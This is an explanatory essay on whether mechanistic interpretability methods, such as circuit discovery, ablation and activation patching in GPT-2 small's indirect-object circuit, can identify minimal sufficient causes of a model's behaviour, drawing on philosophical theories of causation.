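# Whether interpretability methods can isolate the minimal sufficient internal causes of a model's behaviour

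## Circuits, interventions and the question of minimal sufficient causes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Much of the field works by localisation, in which a researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and looks for the parts of the network responsible for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one main line of this work as a search for circuits, which are minimal sets of components that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. Calling a circuit *the* minimal sufficient cause of a behaviour makes several claims at once, and evidence for one of them can leave the others unproven.

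### The transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from those with high weights, which researchers call "attending" to them. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

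Components do not simply hand their results to the next layer. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from that total. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

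where h₀ is the initial encoding of the tokens, Attn is the summed output of a layer's heads and MLP is the output of its MLP block. Since the stream is a plain sum, whatever an early component wrote stays there unless a later component cancels it. A head in the first layer can therefore feed a head in the last layer directly. Elhage and colleagues describe such a link by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one, which shows how far the second picks up what the first wrote. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) extends this kind of score to every eligible pair of heads and neurons in whole models.

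This gives a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from one component to another wherever the output of the first can contribute to the input of the second. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so it has 156 components. About 11,300 edges connect them if each head is treated as a single receiver. The size of the graph depends on what one counts as a node. The more recent models that Li and Subramani studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons.

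### Intervening on activations

A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a particular input. Researchers intervene on an activation by overwriting those numbers partway through the computation and letting the model recompute everything downstream. An ablation replaces the activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and measure how the output changes.

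Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of such a change as a difference between two runs on the same input x:

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here m is a measure of the output, z is the component, z₁ is its natural activation and z₂ is the replacement. The *do* marks a value that the experimenter imposed rather than one the network computed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that there is no randomness inside the network, so a given input and intervention always yield the same activations and output. For that input, the difference between the runs is therefore entirely due to the intervention.

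Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that observation alone cannot establish what causes a model's behaviour. A researcher may find that an activation encodes the grammatical subject of a sentence, for example, without showing that the encoding helps to cause the behaviour. Neuroscientists have the same problem and far weaker tools for solving it. Optogenetics allows them to control genetically targeted neurons with light, but mostly in animals. In humans, they often depend on accidental brain damage, which does not follow the boundaries between functional areas (*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*). In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah explains that researchers studying an artificial network can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, read the strength of every connection and ablate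 any neuron they choose. Another laboratory can then repeat the experiment on the identical network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons.

Neuroscientists also look for populations of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, although *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a dispute over the value of doing so. Unobserved confounding factors make such populations hard to identify in brains, and interactions between elements would make them hard to identify even with perfect access. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) exhaustively damaged a small network that played an arcade game, and compared removing elements one at a time with removing several together. They reasoned that functions often arise from coalitions of interacting elements, so single removals can give a wrong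 estimate of what each member contributes.

### Behaviour, sufficiency, necessity and minimality

A behaviour here is an input-output pattern that a researcher defines by choosing a set of inputs and a metric on the outputs. The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus that of the subject (John). GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

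The behaviour being explained depends on the metric. The same model assigned the right name an average probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy for the same model and task, presumably because the right name has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. A circuit that explains why the model prefers Mary to John does not necessarily explain why it produces a name at all.

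With the behaviour fixed, the other terms follow:

- A **circuit** is a subset of the network's components or edges that someone proposes as the cause of the behaviour.
- A circuit is **sufficient** if it reproduces the behaviour, within a stated tolerance, when the researcher ablates everything outside it.
- A component is **necessary** if ablating it, with the rest of the model intact, destroys or degrades the behaviour.
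- A circuit is **minimal** if it is sufficient and nothing can come out of it without loss of sufficiency. Researchers use this word in several senses of differing strength.

Researchers test whether a set of components is sufficient by keeping it and removing the rest of the model, and whether it is necessary by removing it and keeping the rest. Components can be necessary as a group even if none is necessary alone. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on indirect object identification (IOI) after they knocked out any single MLP block other than the first. By that test, only the first block is necessary, and it is not sufficient by itself. But when they knocked out all eleven later blocks together, the model could no longer do the task.

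### The published circuit for IOI

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small, asking at each step which attention heads fed the ones they had already identified. They found 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
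| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
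| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if an experimenter ablates the name movers |

The main path amounts to a three-step procedure that a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. IOI became a standard test case in large part because this procedure is so easy to understand. The negative heads do not fit it, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

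Wang and colleagues report that the circuit makes up 1.1% of the model, but they count pairs of a head and a token position, since each head matters only at certain positions. Counted as heads, the circuit is 26 out of 144, or 18%. They also never intervened on the MLP blocks when they tested the circuit, so they showed only that the 26 heads preserve 87% of the logit difference while all twelve MLP blocks keep running. The model cannot do the task without most of those blocks.

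The result also depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps whatever is constant across such sentences, such as the fact that a head is processing a name. The 26 heads are thus enough to choose between the names while the rest of the network still supplies a good deal of background information.

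### Why sufficiency is not enough

The whole network always reproduces its own behaviour, so every behaviour has at least one sufficient circuit, but citing the whole network explains nothing. If a smaller set of heads is sufficient, adding a head that is idle on the same inputs usually leaves it sufficient. If 26 heads were enough for IOI and the other 118 did nothing on IOI sentences, adding any of those 118 to the 26 would produce another sufficient set. Including the original, there would be 2¹¹⁸ such sets, a 36-digit number, and only the original would contain no idle heads.

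Real components are seldom completely idle, and adding some of them makes a circuit perform worse. A negative name mover, for example, lowers the logit difference. The sufficiency test also does little to determine which components belong in a circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their published 26-head circuit with a naive 13-head circuit that left out the negative heads, the backup heads and a few heads with less clear roles. The naive circuit's average logit difference is closer to the full model's, so anyone who wanted only a small sufficient set would choose it. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because they also wanted it to respond as the model does when an experimenter damages parts of it. This requirement concerns how the model works and goes well beyond reproducing its output.

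So the claim that some set is the minimal sufficient cause of a behaviour divides into four questions.

Whether a set of components is sufficient depends on the inputs, the metric, the kind of ablation and the tolerance. Whether 87% of the logit difference is enough, for example, depends on the tolerance, and no fact about GPT-2 determines what the tolerance should be.

Showing that a circuit is minimal means ruling out every smaller alternative, which is much harder than removing components one by one until the behaviour breaks. The difficulty is that n components have 2ⁿ subsets. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, not counting those that include neurons or edges.

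A minimal sufficient circuit need not be unique. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical, separate circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either one works. Each circuit is sufficient, and each is minimal in the sense that removing any part breaks it. A researcher who found only one would have a minimal sufficient circuit but would have missed half of the mechanism.

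A high score on a sufficiency test cannot establish whether the model normally uses the circuit. The difference between a condition that causes the behaviour and one that would merely be enough for it matters most for this question. The test runs the circuit with everything around it ablated, which never happens in normal operation. A component may produce the behaviour under ablation but contribute little in the intact network. The backup heads show that parts of the network can change roles under ablation.

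An auditor who relies on a circuit may credit the model with the wrong reason for its behaviour if the circuit contains idle parts or is one of several sufficient circuits. Mueller and colleagues describe a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity or on a superficial cue, such as the mention of a demographic group, and the first is much more likely to generalise safely to new situations. Barez and colleagues also list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. For that task, the auditor has to rule out a second, undiscovered route to the behaviour.

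Because of the same undiscovered route, an editor who deletes the known circuit may leave the behaviour in place. Changing components that the behaviour shares with other behaviours also damages abilities the editor meant to keep. Li and Subramani found that this second risk is common. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating one task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by about as much as ablating a different task's circuit did.

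## How theories of causation exclude irrelevant conditions

Philosophers of science have long struggled to separate the conditions that matter to an outcome from those that merely belong to a sufficient set. Carl Hempel's account of explanation, the leading one in the mid-twentieth century, held that a scientist explains an event by deducing it from a general law and particular facts. Kyburg gave what became a standard counterexample in *Salmon's Paper*, a 1965 comment on work by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Someone casts a dissolving spell on table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the law is true and the conclusion follows, but the spell was irrelevant. In Salmon's own example, a man takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant.

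Salmon later tried to exclude irrelevant conditions by requiring a chain of physical processes from cause to effect. This did not solve the problem of relevance, because irrelevant conditions can also be physically connected to the effect (*Discussion: Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, 1995). In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) imagines a sultan who dies of poison while a heavy courtier stands nearby. The courtier's gravity slightly alters the path of every molecule in the fatal reaction, but nobody would count his weight as a cause of death. The same difficulty arises in a transformer, where nearly every component has some influence on later ones.

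One way to exclude irrelevant conditions is the but-for test used by courts, which counts a condition as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test excludes a spell cast on salt as a cause of the salt dissolving, because salt also dissolves without the spell, but it excludes many real causes too.

### Four components, one of them idle

Suppose a network has four components, A, B, C and D, each of which is either on or off. The output fires if A and B are both on, or if C is on:

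$$\text{output} = (A \wedge B) \vee C$$

In a model with four components, A, B, C and D, the output fires if A and B are both on or if C is on. D has no effect. On the input of interest, all four are on, so the output fires. Ten of the sixteen subsets of these components guarantee the output whatever the others do, but only {A, B} and {C} are minimal, meaning that they would no longer guarantee it if any member were removed. The output still fires if any single component is switched off, so the but-for test counts none of them as a cause. It therefore treats C, which can drive the output by itself, the same as D.

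This is a case of overdetermination, in which two causes act at once and each is enough for the effect. The textbook example is a firing squad whose bullets pass through a man's heart simultaneously. In preemption, by contrast, one cause produces the effect and prevents another sufficient cause from acting. A theory of causation has to reject D here without also rejecting A, B and C.

### Deleting redundant conditions

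Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, began with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned stove could have started a fire too. Nor was it sufficient, since it needed inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But together with those conditions it was enough, and without it they were not. Mackie called this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Formally, A is an INUS condition of a result if, for some X and Y,

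$$(A \wedge X) \vee Y$$

is necessary and sufficient for the result, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the network, X is B and Y is C, so A qualifies, and B qualifies in the same way. C is sufficient by itself, which Mackie covers with the phrase "at least an INUS condition". D never enters the formula, because every sufficient set that contains D stays sufficient without it. The spell drops out of the explanation of the salt for the same reason.

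To say that A actually caused the result, Mackie usually also required that A and X were present and that every rival sufficient condition was absent. By this standard nothing in the network is a cause, because C's presence disqualifies A and B, and their presence disqualifies C. Mackie thought this matched ordinary speech, since people hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death, and he left open whether to add a rule that counts both as causes. But the standard is little help to someone who wants to know which components to inspect.

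Mackie also held that causes are relative to a background, which he called the causal field. If a doctor asks why one man got skin cancer when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the radiation cannot be the answer, because all the men were exposed to it and it is therefore part of the field. Likewise, the MLP blocks that Wang and colleagues left running when they tested their circuit were part of the field, so the test could not have identified any of them as a cause.

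Under this account, an event that is merely correlated with an effect can qualify as its cause. In a case that Strevens adapts from Mackie, horns sound at the same moment on both sides of the Bosphorus. Soldiers on each side assemble when they hear their own horn, and neither horn can be heard across the water. Yet the fact that the European horn sounds, together with the true generalisation that the Asian soldiers assemble whenever it does, entails that they assemble, and the entailment fails without that fact. The European horn is therefore an INUS condition for their assembling. An experimenter who could silence one horn at a time would find that the Asian soldiers still assemble without the European horn. De Souter (2025) explains in *A reductive INUS theory of causation* that later theories in this tradition add further non-redundancy requirements to Mackie's.

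Lawyers arrived at a similar idea because, under the but-for test, neither of two people counts as causing a harm when each independently did enough to cause it. Richard Wright, developing work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were jointly sufficient, and that would not have been sufficient without it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) explains that the condition has to be necessary only to that set, even if other sufficient sets exist. A, B and C therefore all count as causes in the network, and D does not.

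Joseph Halpern objected in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. Wright later answered that the result must follow from the conditions by causal laws, which run from cause to effect, and not merely by logic. Beckers expresses this with equations. A set of variable values is directly sufficient for a result if the result's own equation yields it whatever values the other variables take, and a cause must be linked to its effect by a chain of such steps.

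Even this version can give different verdicts on the same events when causes come in amounts. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Julie's dose is sufficient alone, so Jane's is not necessary to any sufficient set and is not a cause under the NESS test. But if the only alternative the causal model allows Julie is to give half a dose, Jane's half is enough to guarantee the death and counts as a cause, even though neither woman's actions have changed. Activations also come in amounts, so whether a component counts as a cause can depend on which alternative values the experimenter allows for the others.

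Strevens keeps Mackie's method of deletion but restricts what it can start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, his kairetic account starts with true statements that entail the outcome by a derivation that follows the actual causal influences. It then deletes every statement that can be removed while the rest still entail the outcome, and replaces overly specific statements with vaguer ones. For example, if a two-kilogram cannonball broke a jar, the derivation may need only that the ball weighed between one and ten kilograms. The remaining statements describe what made a difference to the outcome. The account excludes the wrong horn because that horn has no influence on the soldiers across the water.

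In the network, deletion always removes D, but what else it removes depends on the order. If C is deleted first, A and B must both stay, whereas deleting A first makes B redundant too and leaves only C. Allowing vaguer statements creates another problem. "Either A and B are on, or C is on" is weaker than a description of either route and still entails the output, so unlimited weakening would produce a statement that does not identify which mechanism is involved. Strevens prevents this with a cohesion requirement, under which the processes that a statement covers must be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. This seems to count against many respectable generalisations whose instances are physically very different. Strevens replies that scientists may treat such details as a presupposed black box, although a deeper explanation would specify them.

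Deleting a condition, as Mackie and Strevens mean it, also differs from ablating a component. Strevens stresses that removing gravity from a set of conditions means leaving it unspecified, so it could have any strength. An ablation always substitutes a particular value. A circuit that passes a sufficiency test under mean ablation has therefore passed for only one setting of the other components on each input, whereas Beckers's definition requires the result to follow for every setting.

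### Changing some components while others stay fixed

Halpern and Judea Pearl instead based their approach on the but-for test. They asked whether the outcome would change if the candidate cause were altered under suitable circumstances, and most of the later dispute has been about which circumstances are suitable. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) simplified the answer by allowing other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under the modified definition, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions.

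- AC1: X really had the values x, and φ really occurred.
- AC2: There are alternative values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that φ fails when X takes the values x′ and W stays at its actual values w.
- AC3: No smaller set contained in X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

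where M is the causal model, u is the background situation and the square brackets contain the interventions.

In the network, switching off A, B or C alone leaves the output firing, and so does switching off A and B together. Switching off C along with either A or B stops it. The actual causes are therefore the sets {A, C} and {B, C}. Halpern calls each member of such a set part of a cause. D is not part of any cause, because any set containing D that stops the output would also stop it without D, and so would fail AC3.

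These sets differ from the minimal sufficient sets, {A, B} and {C}, because a minimal actual cause contains just enough components to turn the output off, whereas a minimal sufficient set contains just enough to keep it on. In this network, a minimal actual cause therefore has to break every route to the output, a fact that also matters for proofs of minimality. If ten components could each fire the output alone, there would be ten minimal sufficient sets of one component each but a single minimal actual cause containing all ten, so "the smallest set responsible for the behaviour" could mean one component or all ten.

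Dyrkolbotn shows that the modified definition gives the same verdicts as the NESS test about Jane and Julie, including the change in verdict when Julie's options change. Jäger, in *Counterfactual Dependence Is Not Sufficient for Causation*, objects to all analyses based on counterfactual dependence, because some laws connect states of affairs at a single time and so create dependence without causation. Halpern does not claim that the definition is the only right one, and knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is. Halpern thinks one can at most show that a definition is useful.

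### A sufficient set that did nothing

Now add an intermediate gate, G, to the route from A and B. G comes on only if A and B are on and C is off, and the output fires if either G or C is on:

$$G = A \wedge B \wedge \neg C, \qquad \text{output} = G \vee C$$

With A, B, C and D all on, C fires the output and keeps G off. A and B contribute nothing. David Lewis, in *Causation As Influence* (2000), calls this kind of preemption "cutting", where one causal chain runs to completion while something cuts the rival chain short.

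The gate does not change the output for any setting of A, B, C and D, so {A, B} and {C} are still the minimal sufficient sets among those four components. An experimenter who could set the four and read only the output could not tell whether C had blocked the other route or worked alongside it.

Deleting redundant conditions does not help. Mackie discusses a man whose excitement guarantees a fatal stroke at 4.55, but who has a fatal heart attack at 4.50. On one reading, the heart attack prevents the stroke by removing some factor that the stroke required, so the rival sufficient condition was never fully present. The corresponding factor in the network is that C is off. The deletion rule removes it, because A and B guarantee the output whether C is off or on. The remaining set, {A, B}, was fully present, and the only fact that showed the route was blocked has been deleted.

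Strevens argues, against a common view, that Mackie's approach can handle preemption without major changes. Suppose a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball, and a second, equally accurate ball arrives a moment later. Any derivation of the breakage from the second throw would have to state, falsely, that the jar was still standing when that ball arrived. Likewise, a derivation of the output from A and B would have to state that G came on. The argument depends on Strevens's requirement that a derivation follow the actual influences, because A and B logically entail the output without any mention of G.

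The result of the NESS test depends on the same choice. If "sufficient" means that setting A and B guarantees the output in the model as a whole, A and B are causes. If it requires Beckers's chain of direct steps, they are not, because they did not help to keep G off, and G's being off did not help to fire the output. However, Beckers points out that in cases like this, C awkwardly counts as a cause of the output whether it is on or off. If C had been off, A and B would have fired the output through G, and C's being off would also have counted as a cause. Beckers fixes this by adding a counterfactual condition to the NESS test, which compares the paths by which the two values of C would bring about the output.

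The modified Halpern-Pearl definition settles the case by freezing G. A and B are on in all three of these runs:

| Run | C | G | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | on | off | fires |
| C switched off, G free to respond | off | on | fires |
| C switched off, G held at its actual value | off | off | does not fire |

In the last run, changing C alone stops the output, so {C} is an actual cause. {A, C} no longer qualifies because it contains {C}. No change to A, B or D affects the output while C is on, so C is the only one of the four that caused it. {A, B} is sufficient and has no unnecessary parts, but it played no role in producing the output. Deleting redundant components excludes D, but excluding A and B requires freezing the gate.

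*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank with the same logic. It rejects all women and checks the credit score only of men. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her sex would not get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit, and changing only her score would not help because the bank rejects all women. But if we change her sex while holding fixed that she never failed a credit check, she gets the loan, which correctly identifies her sex as the cause.

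A sufficiency test on a circuit resembles the middle row of the table. To test whether {A, B} is sufficient, a researcher ablates C, but this turns G on. The circuit then passes the test by using a route that was off in the intact network. GPT-2 small's backup name movers pose the same problem. To rule this out, the researcher would have to record G's activation in the intact run and hold G at that value while ablating C.

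### The price of holding things fixed

That remedy requires G to be among the variables of the model, and the choice of variables can change what counts as a cause. Halpern describes a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough. If the model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause alone, but the two together are. Halpern then adds a variable for "match but no lightning" and lets the fire depend on that or on the lightning. This makes the lightning the sole cause and the match no part of any cause, although the forest may have burnt in exactly the same way. Halpern regards this as a virtue, since the variables express what the modeller cares about. It is more worrying for someone trying to discover how a network works, because the blocked gate has to correspond to something the network computes,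 not just to a convenient way of writing the equations.

Holding a variable fixed can also make something count as a cause when most people would say it isn't one. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, and would also have survived if neither had acted. But if the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern avoids this result by adding judgements about which situations are normal. It is unclear where a researcher would get such judgements for the internal states of a neural network.

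Searching exhaustively for minimal causes also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply the modified definition to the input features of small networks, with the dependencies between features given in advance. Each feature can be part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left free to respond, so n features allow about 3ⁿ combinations. Their algorithm found every minimal cause for models with up to 28 variables within three minutes per case, and 68.7% of the cases had more than one. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would allow about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations, even if each head had only one alternative value. Urbaniak and colleagues avoid exhaustive search by sampling which variables to hold fixed and averaging the results. If only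 a few choices reveal that the outcome depends on a component, the sample may miss them all.

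## What activation patching shows and what redundancy hides

Activation patching is the standard method for changing a transformer's activations or holding them fixed. It replaces them with activations from a run on another input, which the researcher chooses according to the information they want to alter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question. Copying in activations from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language and may leave the recall of the fact untouched.

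This control also hides any component that has the same activation on both inputs, because swapping its values does nothing. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can locate components that track which leader the prompt names, but it will miss any that establish that the answer should be a country. In Mackie's terms, those components belong to the causal field.

### A patching experiment step by step

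*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure using a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output. Storing these activations too makes the reverse swap possible later.
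3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored clean value and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Repeat the third step for every component of interest.

The metric is often the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers usually rescale it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

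Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 0 in the patched run. The recovery is then 0.5, so the patch restored half of the lost preference for "Paris". A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

### Restoring, corrupting and isolating a set

Researchers use the same swap in three different tests, and the results do not mean the same thing.

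- In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores a set of components to their clean activations. If the behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it.
- In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and gives the set its corrupted activations. If the behaviour breaks, the set was necessary, at least as a group.
- To isolate a circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient in the sense that circuit research normally intends.

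The four-component network, whose output fires if A and B are both on or if C is on, shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose all four components are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| Set | Denoising the set | Noising the set | Isolating the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} or {B} | silent | fires | silent |
| {C} | fires | fires | fires |
| {D} | silent | fires | silent |
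| {A, B} | fires | fires | fires |
| {A, C} or {B, C} | fires | silent | fires |

Noising one component at a time has no effect, because either C alone or A and B together can still produce the output. Denoising one at a time reveals only C. In both tests, A and B give the same results as D, which is idle. A researcher can detect the route through A and B only by testing sets of components, either denoising A and B together or noising C along with A or B. The two pairs that stop the output when noised, {A, C} and {B, C}, are also the sets that Halpern's modified definition counts as actual causes.

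Denoising and isolation agree throughout this table because none of the four components feeds another. In a transformer, the two methods often disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" in response to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its stored activation already reflects the head's clean-run output. Isolating the neuron fails, because the head that supplies its input now has the wrong activation. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit. It can show that information passes through a component without showing which earlier components produced it.

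### Why the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising and denoising estimate different quantities. Let Y be the output, a the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M the component, so that Y(a, M(a′)) is the output of a clean run in which M has its corrupted value. The difference between the two effects is an interaction term:

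$$INT = \underbrace{[Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))]}_{\text{noising effect}} - \underbrace{[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')]}_{\text{denoising effect}}$$

The interaction term measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the interaction for C in the network above is 0 − 1 = −1, which is typical of a component with a substitute. The interaction is +1 for a component that has no substitute and works only in combination with another. It is 0 for A, because A shows no effect in either direction, and it is also 0 for D. An interaction of zero is therefore not evidence that a component is idle.

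Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank the attention heads of several models by effect. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation on IOI was 0.919 (1 would mean the same order) when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, and with that corruption it was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. Noising also understates the effect of the backup name movers because other heads can substitute for them. Denoising gives scores near zero to the duplicate token heads and previous token heads, which matter only if other heads are working too.

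Many benchmarks for circuit methods would not reveal this problem. They use transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, so the true circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these and found almost no interaction in 99. A method that patches one component at a time can do well on these models but still miss important parts of a trained one.

### The choice of replacement value

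Zhang and Nanda found in 2023 that the way a prompt is corrupted can change which components seem to matter. They either replaced the key word with a similar one, such as another landmark, or added random noise to the model's initial encoding of it. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the encodings. Earlier work had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP blocks. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but found a much weaker one with word replacement. Across their settings, noise made the peak two to five times as high.

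The methods also selected different heads for IOI in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Using probability as the metric, they detected one of the three main name movers with word replacement, but neither of the two duplicate token heads they were looking for. With noise, they detected none of the name movers and one of the duplicate token heads. Noise also made head 0.10 seem to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had shown that it helps by signalling which name is repeated. On the noised prompts, the head largely stopped attending to the first occurrence of that name. Zhang and Nanda suspected that the noise had pushed activations outside their normal range and broken the mechanism they were trying to measure.

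Zero and mean ablation can cause the same problem. For most components, an activation of zero has no special meaning, although it is a more natural choice for learned features that are off on most inputs. A mean may be a value that the model never produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, which no input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats an argument by Chan and colleagues that, for this reason, values from other inputs are better replacements than zeros or means. Those values are at least individually realistic, but a patched run still mixes activations from two inputs, and no single input might produce that mixture.

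Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They asked models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite truth value and differed in only one detail. For a given neuron, they defined the dose of a replacement value v as

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement.

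Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and a researcher uses zero ablation to remove the neuron's information. On the true statement this gives a dose of −2, which pushes the signal well past the value for "false". On the false statement the dose is +2, which strengthens the existing signal. Mean ablation comes closer to neutral on average, but it can still give a large dose when the neuron's activations on the two statements in a pair are nearly equal. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the data determines the dose in all the standard methods, so the experimenter cannot control how it varies from prompt to prompt.

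The replacement also determines how much an isolated circuit has to compute. Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences, which supplied their 26 heads with background information that zeros would not have. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders surveyed these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

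### The choice of metric

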